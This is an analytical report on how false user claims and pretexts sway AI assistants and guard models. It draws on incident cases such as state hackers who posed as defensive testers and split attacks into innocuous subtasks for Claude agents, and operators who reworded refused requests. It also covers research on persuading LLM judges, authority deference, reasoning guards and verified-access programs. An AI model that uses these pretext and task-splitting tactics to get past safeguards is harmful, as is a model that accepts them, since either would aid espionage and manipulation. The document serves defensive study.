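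Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group better known as MuddyWater, which was refused help while researching custom malware. Its members posed as a student finishing a university project or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google doesn't make clear how often this worked.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a more elaborate pretext. APT31, a group based in China, gave Gemini an expert cybersecurity persona and falsely presented the user as a security researcher testing a tool. It then directed Gemini to analyze possible ways into specific targets in the United States. The persona only sets the model's role, while the researcher story is a context claim about the user. Google describes the result as automated intelligence gathering, which suggests that APT31 got at least some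 of what it wanted, but not that Gemini would have refused without the story.

Gemini did refuse when UNC795, another group based in China, tried to create capabilities that violate Google's policies. Google mentions no pretext in that case, so the refusal is weak evidence of how well Gemini resists false context.

### Defensive testing as a cover for espionage

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

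The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to engage in the attack. But the operators had also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking a login, and assigned them to separate Claude agents.

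The false claim gave an innocent explanation for suspicious work, and splitting the work made each task look less suspicious. An agent asked only to check logins may not need a reason, since administrators do that all the time, but an agent asked to break into a bank's network does. The claim therefore probably helped most when the overall aim was visible, such as when the operators first named a target. Splitting probably helped most later, when the tasks included creating a backdoor account and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. Those tasks are odd in a defensive test, and the cover story would have been harder to believe if one agent had considered them all together.

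The separation can't have been complete, though. Anthropic writes that the agents lacked the broader malicious context, but also that Claude kept track of operations across sessions lasting several days. Some agents may well have had enough information to doubt the story. Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt that used only the claim or only the splitting, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

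Malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group calls HONESTCUE suggests that attackers don't always need false context. The malware sends Gemini a fixed request for computer code, then uses that code to download and run a second program. Google considers the request not malicious in itself and unlikely to seem so to anyone who doesn't know about the malware. A moderation model that ignored every unverified claim would still have no reason to block it.

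### Rewording, and claims that would have been true

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its operator presented it as a defense against disinformation, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the operator told this to Claude or only to outsiders. Claude refused several requests and recognized one document as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building toward the same capability.

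In a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, the operator used Claude to score radio staff partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Naming those people would have exposed them to action by the security forces.

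In these two cases, the operators mostly changed how they described the work, and Anthropic reports no new claim about who they were. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about false credentials than the competition pretext is, but they show the same persistence after a refusal.

Anthropic mentions no false pretext in its main cyber cases from this period. The attackers may still have used one, because Anthropic describes their operations in much more detail than their prompts. Some attackers ran openly available penetration-testing software, which may make the work look like professional testing without the attacker having to write anything.

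Several of these attackers could also have made true claims about themselves. Two members of a Chinese espionage operation were computing undergraduates, and one had interned at a security company. In another case, an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies claimed to have also collected legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting vulnerabilities) of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Anthropic doesn't report that any of these attackers mentioned these facts to Claude. If they had, a system that could detect every lie would not have flagged those statements.

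### What stopped them

In the espionage campaign, the assistant accepted the false claim, and monitoring of its activity eventually caught the operators. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, with thousands of requests at its peak, several per second. The company banned the accounts over the following ten days, but by then the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic later improved its cyber-focused classifiers. It doesn't disclose whether they had flagged any of the individual requests, so we can't tell whether the claim misled them, they missed the requests for another reason, or they raised an alarm that led to the investigation.

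In the competition case, Gemini caught the first request but not the reworded one. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the actor's accounts and other assets but did not explain how it had identified the actor. MuddyWater exposed itself by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

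Days of activity and working files are harder to fake than a single message, but the company often sees them only after the assistant has given some help.

Account review can also miss attackers. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and found a network of fake political posts in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. In another case, a lone hacktivist used stolen access keys and mixed malicious requests with the real owners' traffic, which makes an account's history less reliable evidence of who is using it.

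### When the person at risk is the user

In the Raine lawsuit, the person who allegedly gave a false purpose was also the one at risk. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

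Adam allegedly got past some of ChatGPT's warnings by presenting his questions as material for fiction, according to press coverage of the suit. His parents also allege, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of safety. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes a tenfold increase in self-harm flags on Adam's account while ChatGPT kept the conversation going. The organization advised the family's lawyers, so it isn't a neutral source.

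OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, Bloomberg Law, 2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's defense also cites misuse of ChatGPT and limits on the company's liability.

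If the allegation about the flags is correct, OpenAI's monitoring detected the danger despite the fictional framing. The failure would then be in what the company had its systems do after a flag, which a guard better at judging context claims would not fix.

OpenAI's own account also weakens the idea that its systems couldn't have known the stated purpose was false. If Adam had described his suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, the chat history contained true context that conflicted with a purely fictional purpose. A guard could detect that conflict without verifying anything, but only if it read the history as well as the latest message. The disclosure could help only with requests that came after it. The 100 referrals don't settle the question, because an assistant can recommend a helpline and still answer the next request.

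No ruling has yet resolved these disputes. A February 2026 order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* joined the Raine suit with 11 others and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and Matthew Raine opposed it. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the state's Judicial Council then ordered the cases coordinated in San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reported 33 coordinated suits on December 1, 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, still treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

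### How much can incident reports prove?

Incident reports have an advantage over laboratory tests because they involve real malicious users. Google and Anthropic can often tell from other evidence that a user claiming to be a student works for an intelligence service. One well-documented case is enough to prove that attackers use false context and that an assistant sometimes helps them afterward.

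It takes much more to estimate how often the tactic works. Suppose a share $s$ of all attempts with a false claim succeed, and the company detects a share $d_s$ of the successful attempts and $d_f$ of the failed ones. Among the attempts it detects, the share that succeeded is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s\,d_s}{s\,d_s + (1-s)\,d_f}$$

The success rate among detected attempts equals the true rate only if the company detects successes and failures equally often, or if every attempt has the same outcome. The detection rates probably differ, because a refusal can draw attention to an account. For example, if half of 1,000 hypothetical attempts succeed, and the company detects 10% of the successes and 40% of the failures, it records 50 successes and 200 failures. The tactic then appears to work 20% of the time rather than 50%.

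The company then chooses which cases to publish, which can bias the evidence in the other direction. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. If the company in the example published 30 of its successes and 10 of its failures, readers would see a success rate of 75%, although the true rate is still 50%.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Apart from one case in which someone illicitly copied a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against cyberattacks. Those safeguards may have deterred or blocked attackers, but successful attackers may also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can observe only Claude, although it thinks the espionage case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. Google's cases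 support that view with respect to false pretexts.

The most important missing figure for a guard's designer is how many honest people make the same claims. Without it, the designer can't calculate a likelihood ratio, and more reports of attackers posing as competition players wouldn't help. The companies could estimate the ratio from data they already hold. They could count how often users add a purpose or profession after a refusal, and compare accounts they later ban on unrelated evidence of abuse with accounts they don't ban. The estimate would be rough because the bans would miss some attackers.

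## Does reasoning make a guard easier or harder to persuade?

Writing out an analysis could help a reasoning guard detect that a user's stated purpose makes no sense, or it could give a false purpose more influence. Both outcomes are plausible, and no published experiment has established which one occurs in guard models.

### The two arguments

If a user's stated purpose is true, it suggests what they need, how much detail would be enough, and what they probably know already. A guard that writes out these implications can compare them with the request. It may find that the request doesn't fit the purpose, or that the user wants more detail than the purpose requires. A classifier that produces a score in one step can learn common mismatches from examples, but it will probably do worse on purposes that weren't in those examples.

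Reasoning may make a guard easier to persuade because each sentence a language model writes depends on the ones before it. Once the guard has written that the user is a teacher, its later sentences tend to treat that as settled. The guard then checks what the policy permits for teachers and finds that it permits the request. Every later step can be valid even though the first was a guess. In the earlier calculation, the guard should track the chance $p$ that the user is malicious. A guard that adopts the user's claim as a premise acts as if $p$ were 0, which amounts to giving the claim an infinite likelihood ratio.

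Suppose a textbook publisher runs a chatbot whose policy permits answer keys for teachers but not for students. A user claims to be a teacher planning a review lesson and asks for the answers to a multiple-choice test, as letters only, without the working. A guard could reason in either of these ways:

| Step | Testing the claim | Adopting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| User | May be a teacher, or a student who wants the answers | Is a teacher |
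| Policy | Permits answer keys for teachers, forbids them for students | Permits answer keys for teachers |
| Request | A review lesson needs the working, but the user wants only the letters | The user wants only the letters because a teacher already knows the working |
| Verdict | Blocked | Allowed |

Both analyses mention the request for letters only. It counts against the user in one, but in the other the guard gives an innocent explanation for it.

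Testing the claim can also fail. It would block a real teacher who wants just a quick list of letters, and pass a student who also asks for the working. The check catches people whose request doesn't match their story, but no text-only guard can catch someone who writes exactly what a teacher would write. *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* (2025) found that attackers can also mislead guardrails that rely on detecting intent.

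Some of the earlier evidence suggests that reasoning can help a model test a claim. In Kanaan and colleagues' experiments, agents took fewer harmful actions when they first had to rate how credible a notice was. But those agents were required to assess credibility, and a guard that reasons freely about a policy may never assess whether the user is telling the truth.

### Persuading a grader

The most direct evidence that reasoning can make a model easier to persuade comes from mathematics grading. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which people then checked. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a short piece of persuasive text irrelevant to the mathematics.

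The researchers tried seven persuasion techniques. The table covers four of the judges on all six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | What the added text appeals to | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort, which deserves a fair return | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | The judge's own past verdicts | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
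| Identity | The judge's role and values | 20 of 24 | 2.33% |
| Authority | An expert's approval | 18 of 24 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | The judge's expertise | 16 of 24 | 1.21% |
| Majority | Wide agreement | 11 of 24 | 1.41% |
| Pity | The writer's difficult circumstances | 7 of 24 | 0.89% |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect. Any rise in the score, however small, counted as a success, so a technique that did nothing would still succeed in about half the cases. Against that baseline, appeals to the majority or to pity showed no sign of working overall. The averages also leave out every case where the score fell.

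The largest rise from a single technique was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was harder to persuade. An expert's supposed approval lowered its scores on five of the six benchmarks, and claims of wide agreement lowered them on all six, by about 4.5% on average. So a judge can treat an irrelevant endorsement as a bad sign, as some assistants seem to do with claims of authorization. Size alone didn't protect the judges from persuasion, which succeeded more often on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than on the 8-billion-parameter one.

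Hwang and colleagues then tried two changes to the judge's instructions. A warning to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution weakened some techniques, including consistency and pity, but did not help against identity or reciprocity. As the argument against reasoning predicts, asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the inflation worse, because the judge often included the persuasive text in its justification for the score.

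These results are weak evidence for a general conclusion. The researchers tested the two changes on only one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, and one benchmark. Under the ordinary instructions, none of the techniques had raised that judge's scores on the benchmark by more than 1.8%, so the changes had little inflation to amplify or remove. Qwen 2.5 14B is also a general model that was prompted to think step by step, and a model trained to reason might have produced a different result.

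The mechanism could plausibly apply to moderation, since a guard, like a judge, can copy a text's description of itself into its analysis. The size of the effect is harder to extrapolate, because a guard's verdict is usually a yes or a no, and a 2% shift in a score changes the verdict only when the score was already close to the threshold.

The remedy only partly works for a guard. A grader loses nothing by ignoring who approved a solution, because approval doesn't make the mathematics right. A guard can likewise ignore flattery and pity, which aren't evidence of whether an answer is safe. But if it ignored everything users say about their work, it would also ignore the nurse. Its instructions would have to distinguish pressure on the guard from evidence about the user, and an appeal to expertise can be both.

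### Deference to experts and to sources

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, examined appeals to expertise more closely. They gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added a line in which someone endorsed one of the answers. The endorser had one of four levels of expertise, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician.

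Models generally deferred more to people of higher rank. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, answered 54.3% of the questions in one medical set correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a physician did. The model also became more confident. When a physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points.

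Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. Two versions of Olmo 3.1 32B allow a fairly direct comparison. On a second medical set, a physician's wrong endorsement lowered the reasoning version's score by 27.7 points and the ordinary version's by 26.3.

But the experiment didn't let any of the models reason. To avoid random variation, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the answers A to D, without having it write anything. Two of the reasoning models scored 26% and 28% on the first medical set without an endorsement, which is about chance and suggests that the setup didn't suit them. The result therefore shows that training a model to reason doesn't remove its deference before it starts writing, but it doesn't show whether the model would have corrected or defended its answer while writing.

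Models may treat an answer very differently depending on whether the user or someone else vouches for it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer, attributed either to a verified source or to the user, who claimed to be an expert in the field. When the note cited a verified source, seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right. The table gives the change in the share of wrong answers for five of the models.

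| Model | Wrong answer from a "verified source" | Wrong answer from an "expert" user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 points | +20.8 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 points | +15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 barely responded to a note claiming the user was an expert, but they responded strongly to one that called its source verified, even though neither note offered any proof. But Gemini resisted both notes, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

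Kumar and Chopra tested whether the two kinds of deference have separate causes inside a model. They compared the model's internal activations with and without each note, took the average difference as a direction in activation space, and removed the component along that direction while the model answered. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 77.5 points but slightly increased agreement with a wrong user. Removing the user direction mainly reduced agreement with the user. Two other model families showed broadly the same separation, although in one, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

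Developers have trained assistants to be less inclined to agree with whatever users assert, but these results suggest that assistants can still defer to sources almost as much after such training. A guard could similarly discount a user's claim to be a nurse but accept a pasted document that describes the user as one. The user supplied both, so both claims are unverified, and testing how the guard handles one wouldn't show how it handles the other.

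OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from the general model GPT-OSS-20B, so the guard may have inherited some of this deference, though its training as a guard may have removed it. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a false context that named an institution changed almost none of the guard's verdicts.

In both authority studies, the models had some information about the right answer but deferred to the authority anyway. A guard has no such information about whether a user is a nurse, so it might defer more readily. It might also defer less readily, because guard training includes many examples of deceptive requests, while trivia questions rarely involve deception. Neither study compared the same model with and without written reasoning, so they show how strongly authority can sway a model but not whether reasoning helps it resist.

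### Does the written reasoning affect the verdict?

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* did make that comparison, on ordinary moderation. It trained two versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the GuardReasoner data, one to write its reasoning before the verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Averaged over three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, the small classifier released with the study, scored 82.90.

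The study also looked for evidence that the reasoning guard's verdict was settled before it wrote its reasoning. When the guard wrote new reasoning for the same input several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. The study then trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of its reasoning, and applied it to earlier states. The classifier's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. The study concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the guard has already reached.

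The first of these findings is weaker than it looks. Someone who does a long division five times will usually get the same answer, but that doesn't show the working was unnecessary. The internal states are better evidence, although average confidence could stay flat while rising on some inputs and falling on others.

If the study is right, both arguments about reasoning fail for this kind of guard. A false claim would influence the guard as it reads the message, and the written analysis would neither test the claim nor make it more persuasive. Training GuardReasoner on reasons written to fit known labels may encourage this. A guard rewarded for correct verdicts, as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner was, might depend more on its written analysis, but the study didn't test such a guard.

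Nor can its benchmarks settle how reasoning affects responses to false context. Suppose a share $d$ of the test items depend on detecting a false claim. If reasoning changes accuracy by $\Delta_d$ on those items and by $\Delta_r$ on the rest, the overall change is

$$\Delta = d\,\Delta_d + (1-d)\,\Delta_r$$

If $d$ is 1% and scores on the other items don't change, a 30-point swing on the deceptive items would move the total by 0.3 points. The standard deviation between training runs in the study was as high as 0.4. A difference of 0.07 is therefore compatible with reasoning either greatly helping or greatly hurting a guard's resistance to false claims.

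The labels are also a problem, because a guard misled by a false claim is scored as correct if the claim misled the annotator too. The benchmark's creators can catch this mistake only if they know that the claim is false, for example because they wrote it themselves.

A single linear boundary in LeanGuard's internal representation separated harmful from harmless items quite well (AUC 0.926), so reasoning may add little on the benchmarks. According to the study, reasoning should help when a decision takes several steps, such as applying rules that combine or looking something up with a tool. Checking a stated purpose is such a decision, because the guard has to work out what the purpose requires and then compare that with the request.

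A better test would train one model with and without reasoning, as the study did, but use matched requests with true and false claims. If reasoning raised the true-claim flip rate $T$ and lowered the false-claim flip rate $F$, it would be helping the guard tell true claims from false ones. If it raised both, it would only be making the guard more likely to accept any claim.

Reasoning may have another drawback for operators who want to block very few honest users. When each guard in the study was set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught only 10.1%. The two guards are different kinds of model, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also reports that reasoning can reduce the share of harmful cases caught at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice, even though it improves accuracy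 in safety detection.

The likely cause is that the guard's confidence moves toward 0 or 1 once it has written an argument, leaving few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. A guard that has accepted a false claim would then confidently label the request "safe", and software that sends uncertain cases to a second check would let it through.

### Weighing a safe and an unsafe reading

One response to one-sided reasoning is to make the guard argue both sides. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) criticizes guards such as GuardReasoner for learning from reasoning that supports a predetermined answer. The paper's guard, ARBITER, writes the strongest plausible innocent and harmful readings of a request, then chooses the one that the request supports better. The base model writes ARBITER's training examples without seeing the correct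 label.

The label still enters during training, which rewards ARBITER for a comparison that sides with the labeled answer. The researchers also changed how the training counts errors. Ordinary training averages the error over every piece of the output, so hundreds of words of reasoning can drown out the one word that gives the verdict. ARBITER's training averages the error within each part of the output, such as the reasoning or the label, and then adds up the parts:

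$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the average error on part $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is that part's weight.

This change seems to have mattered more than arguing both sides. The researchers trained each version separately on each of three datasets and tested it on all three, which gives nine comparisons. With ordinary training, two-sided reasoning had a lower F1 than no reasoning in eight of the nine. With the new method, two-sided reasoning beat one-sided reasoning in seven of the nine, by about 1 point on average. Islam and colleagues don't report results for the new method without reasoning, so part of ARBITER's advantage over plain classifiers could come from the training method alone.

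ARBITER takes almost 10 seconds per request when it handles them one at a time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced a faster successor, LR-Guard, which learns from ARBITER to represent the two readings and the comparison as internal states instead of text. LR-Guard processes the request and 32 special tokens (8 for the safe reading, 8 for the unsafe one and 16 for the comparison) in a single pass, which makes it about 19 times as fast as ARBITER.

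After the verdict, a separate component can turn the internal states back into readable reasoning. One annotator checked 100 of these reconstructions, and the conclusion matched the guard's verdict in 85. An operator who asked why the guard blocked a nurse would therefore sometimes get an explanation that didn't support the block.

LR-Guard's false positive rate varies widely with the test. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, and harmful prompts for contrast. LR-Guard flagged 4.0% of the 250 harmless prompts and ARBITER flagged 4.8%, a difference of two prompts. LR-Guard also missed more of the harmful prompts (4.5%, compared with 3.0% for ARBITER), so it may just be slightly more lenient.

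On WildJailbreak, a collection built around attempts to get past safeguards, LR-Guard flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts and missed 3.3% of the harmful ones. The version used in both tests was trained on WildGuardMix. It flagged 6.1% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix's test set but 40.1% of those in another dataset, AEGIS2.0, probably because the two datasets use different criteria for what counts as unsafe. An operator therefore can't use the 4.0% on XSTest to predict how many of its own honest users LR-Guard would block.

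Islam and colleagues did not compare LR-Guard's verdicts on the same request with and without a false claim. Some of the WildJailbreak prompts may well contain false context, but the results aren't broken down by type of attack. XSTest mainly measures whether a guard interprets words correctly in context, such as "bombing" in a student's worry about a test. A guard can do well on it and still accept false claims, such as a user's claim to be a nurse.

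Arguing both sides should at least make a guard more likely to consider that a claim might be false before adopting it. But malicious users write false claims to support the innocent reading, and the guard chooses the reading that the request supports better. If "better supported" means more probable, the guard allows a request whenever the probability $p$ that the user is malicious is below one half. This rule is right only when the harm $H$ from answering a malicious user equals the benefit $B$ of answering an honest one. With $H = 50B$, as in the earlier example, the guard should block whenever $p$ is above about 2%, even though the innocent reading is almost certainly true at that threshold.

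## What can be verified outside the conversation?

A guard model that generates arguments for and against allowing a request still bases both on the request alone. Verified context, such as a checked nursing license, adds a second input through a channel the user can't write to. The probability of allowing a request $x$ is then $g(x, v)$ instead of $g(x)$, where $v$ is what the system has verified about the account.

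Suppose a share $r_h$ of honest senders and a share $r_m$ of malicious ones use an account with a valid credential, such as a nursing license. A guard that ignored the text and allowed only those accounts would have a gap of $r_h - r_m$ between its allow rates for the two groups, even if both groups wrote exactly the same things. The likelihood ratio of the credential is $r_h/r_m$, and attackers can't lower it to 1 by changing what they write. They would have to steal accounts, forge documents or hold real licenses.

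In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 senders are malicious, and in the strict case where $H = 1000B$, a typed hospital claim isn't enough. If 60% of honest senders have a credential and 1% of malicious senders have obtained one, allowing requests with a credential lets through 5,880 honest senders and 2 malicious ones, for $5{,}880B$ of benefit and $2{,}000B$ of harm. If 3% of malicious senders obtain one, the harm rises to $6{,}000B$ and the guard should block again. So verification can be imperfect, but for dangerous requests it has to exclude nearly all malicious senders.

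### From a document to a permission

A credential starts with someone who knows the fact, such as a nursing regulator, an employer or the government that issued a passport. The AI company or its contractor then has to check that the fact applies to the applicant. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which loosens cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. For professional evidence, Anthropic wants links to sources it can check itself, such as a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, presumably because the applicant could have made up the contents.

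The check happens before the requests, so the company has to tie the result to an account. Anthropic's approval covers one organization account and doesn't extend to the customer's other accounts. OpenAI requires individuals in its cyber program to register a physical security key, not a passkey stored on a phone. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy off the device.

The credential affects only some requests. Anthropic's cyber approval leaves its biology safeguards in place, and on Anthropic's larger plans an administrator decides which workspaces or roles get the access. In OpenAI's coding app, approved users must switch the access on before making a request.

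Credentials need to expire because facts change and secrets can leak. Anthropic requires approved organizations that use API keys (passwords for software) to replace them at least every seven days. If a theft is equally likely at any moment, a stolen key works for three and a half days on average. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys even in its lowest tier. But a fresh login is only evidence that the same person controls the account, and that person may have changed jobs since the check. OpenAI's biology program contractually requires customers to report any material change.

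The company also needs a way to revoke access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can withdraw a person's approval if that person turns off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying key. The person then has to verify their identity again.

### What security professionals can unlock

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. Anthropic's program had one level of access until October 6, 2026, when the company introduced three.

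| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks | What it leaves blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration, description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, validating vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of a security program, accreditation or qualified testers | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Testing critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques |
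| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids | Activities banned in every tier |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, enterprises, governments | Identity, intended use, risk | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards stay on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Review of the organization and its security work | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

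Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent, so what a verified professional says about their intent can still count against them, even though that statement is unverified.

These programs affect guards directly. Anthropic says its program gives qualifying professionals "reduced blocking classifiers". In an earlier, simpler arrangement, Anthropic vetted some users by hand, checking their organization's legitimacy, policy compliance and information security, and gave them models whose output its classifiers didn't restrict. Users don't have to persuade the guard of anything in either case. OpenAI promises only "reduced refusals", and the surrounding system can still block its approved users' requests or the model itself can refuse them, for example when a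 request seems too ambiguous.

A credential doesn't establish permission for a particular job. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, which test their employer's systems by attacking them, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This only commits the team to getting permission for future tests, so when a member later names a target, Claude has confirmation that the tester is approved but not that the target's owner has agreed.

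Anthropic initially invited organizations to join Project Glasswing rather than taking applications. It launched the project in April 2026 to give a small group of organizations its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In June it added 150 organizations in power, healthcare, communications and other sectors, for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new members. Fortune (2026) describes the later Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, so Glasswing gave its members a less restricted model rather than a moderation model more likely to accept their claims.

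An invitation list avoids most fraudulent applications, but it leaves out every qualified defender the company hasn't thought to invite. Anthropic has since opened a wider route through its verification program, all three tiers of which now include Mythos models. Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. In 2026, US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5. According to the announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored access to a set of US organizations once the government approved.

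### Access for biologists

Through its biology programs, OpenAI approves institutions but not independent individuals. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organization has to prove its identity and show that the applicant is affiliated with it and authorized to apply. Its research purpose also has to fit its mission. If approved, it can use OpenAI's mainline models for the work it described, such as vaccine development or genomics.

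GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for the life sciences, has stricter entry requirements. When it launched in April 2026, OpenAI limited it to organizations with strong security controls that do legitimate research to improve human health, and the first customers included Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The lower of its two tiers covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and is monitored more closely than the higher tier, which supports frontier research and includes the newest model. Labs at US universities have a separate route to access, but one lab's approval doesn't cover another just because its members have a university email address, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

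Anthropic moved later in biology. In August 2026, it acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research, because requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model. The company promised to close the gap through trusted access, and it now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists and cyberdefenders.

### Building the user's role into the model

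The simplest way to use a credential is to give approved accounts a different guard or model. Researchers have also tried training one assistant to answer differently depending on the user's authenticated role. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) used two roles, a trusted expert and a layperson.

In their system, the software authenticates the user outside the chat, and a small language model then rewords the question. The researchers had split that model's less common vocabulary at random into two halves, one for each role. When the small model chooses its next word $w$, it starts from its usual score $\ell(w)$ and uses

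$$\ell_{\text{role}}(w) = \begin{cases} \ell(w) & \text{if } w \text{ is in the role's vocabulary} \\ \ell(w) - k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers set $k = 10$, which reduces the odds of choosing a word from the wrong half by a factor of about 22,000. The meaning of the question barely changes, but its wording now indicates the user's role. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini to answer restricted questions written in the expert's vocabulary and refuse those written in the layperson's. Copying an expert's style doesn't help a layperson, because the software rewords that message too.

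The expert and layperson roles sent GPT-4o the same original medical exam questions, from a dataset outside the training data. The model answered 94.6% of the experts' questions and refused all of the laypeople's. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same model answered all of the experts' questions but refused only 1.0% of the laypeople's.

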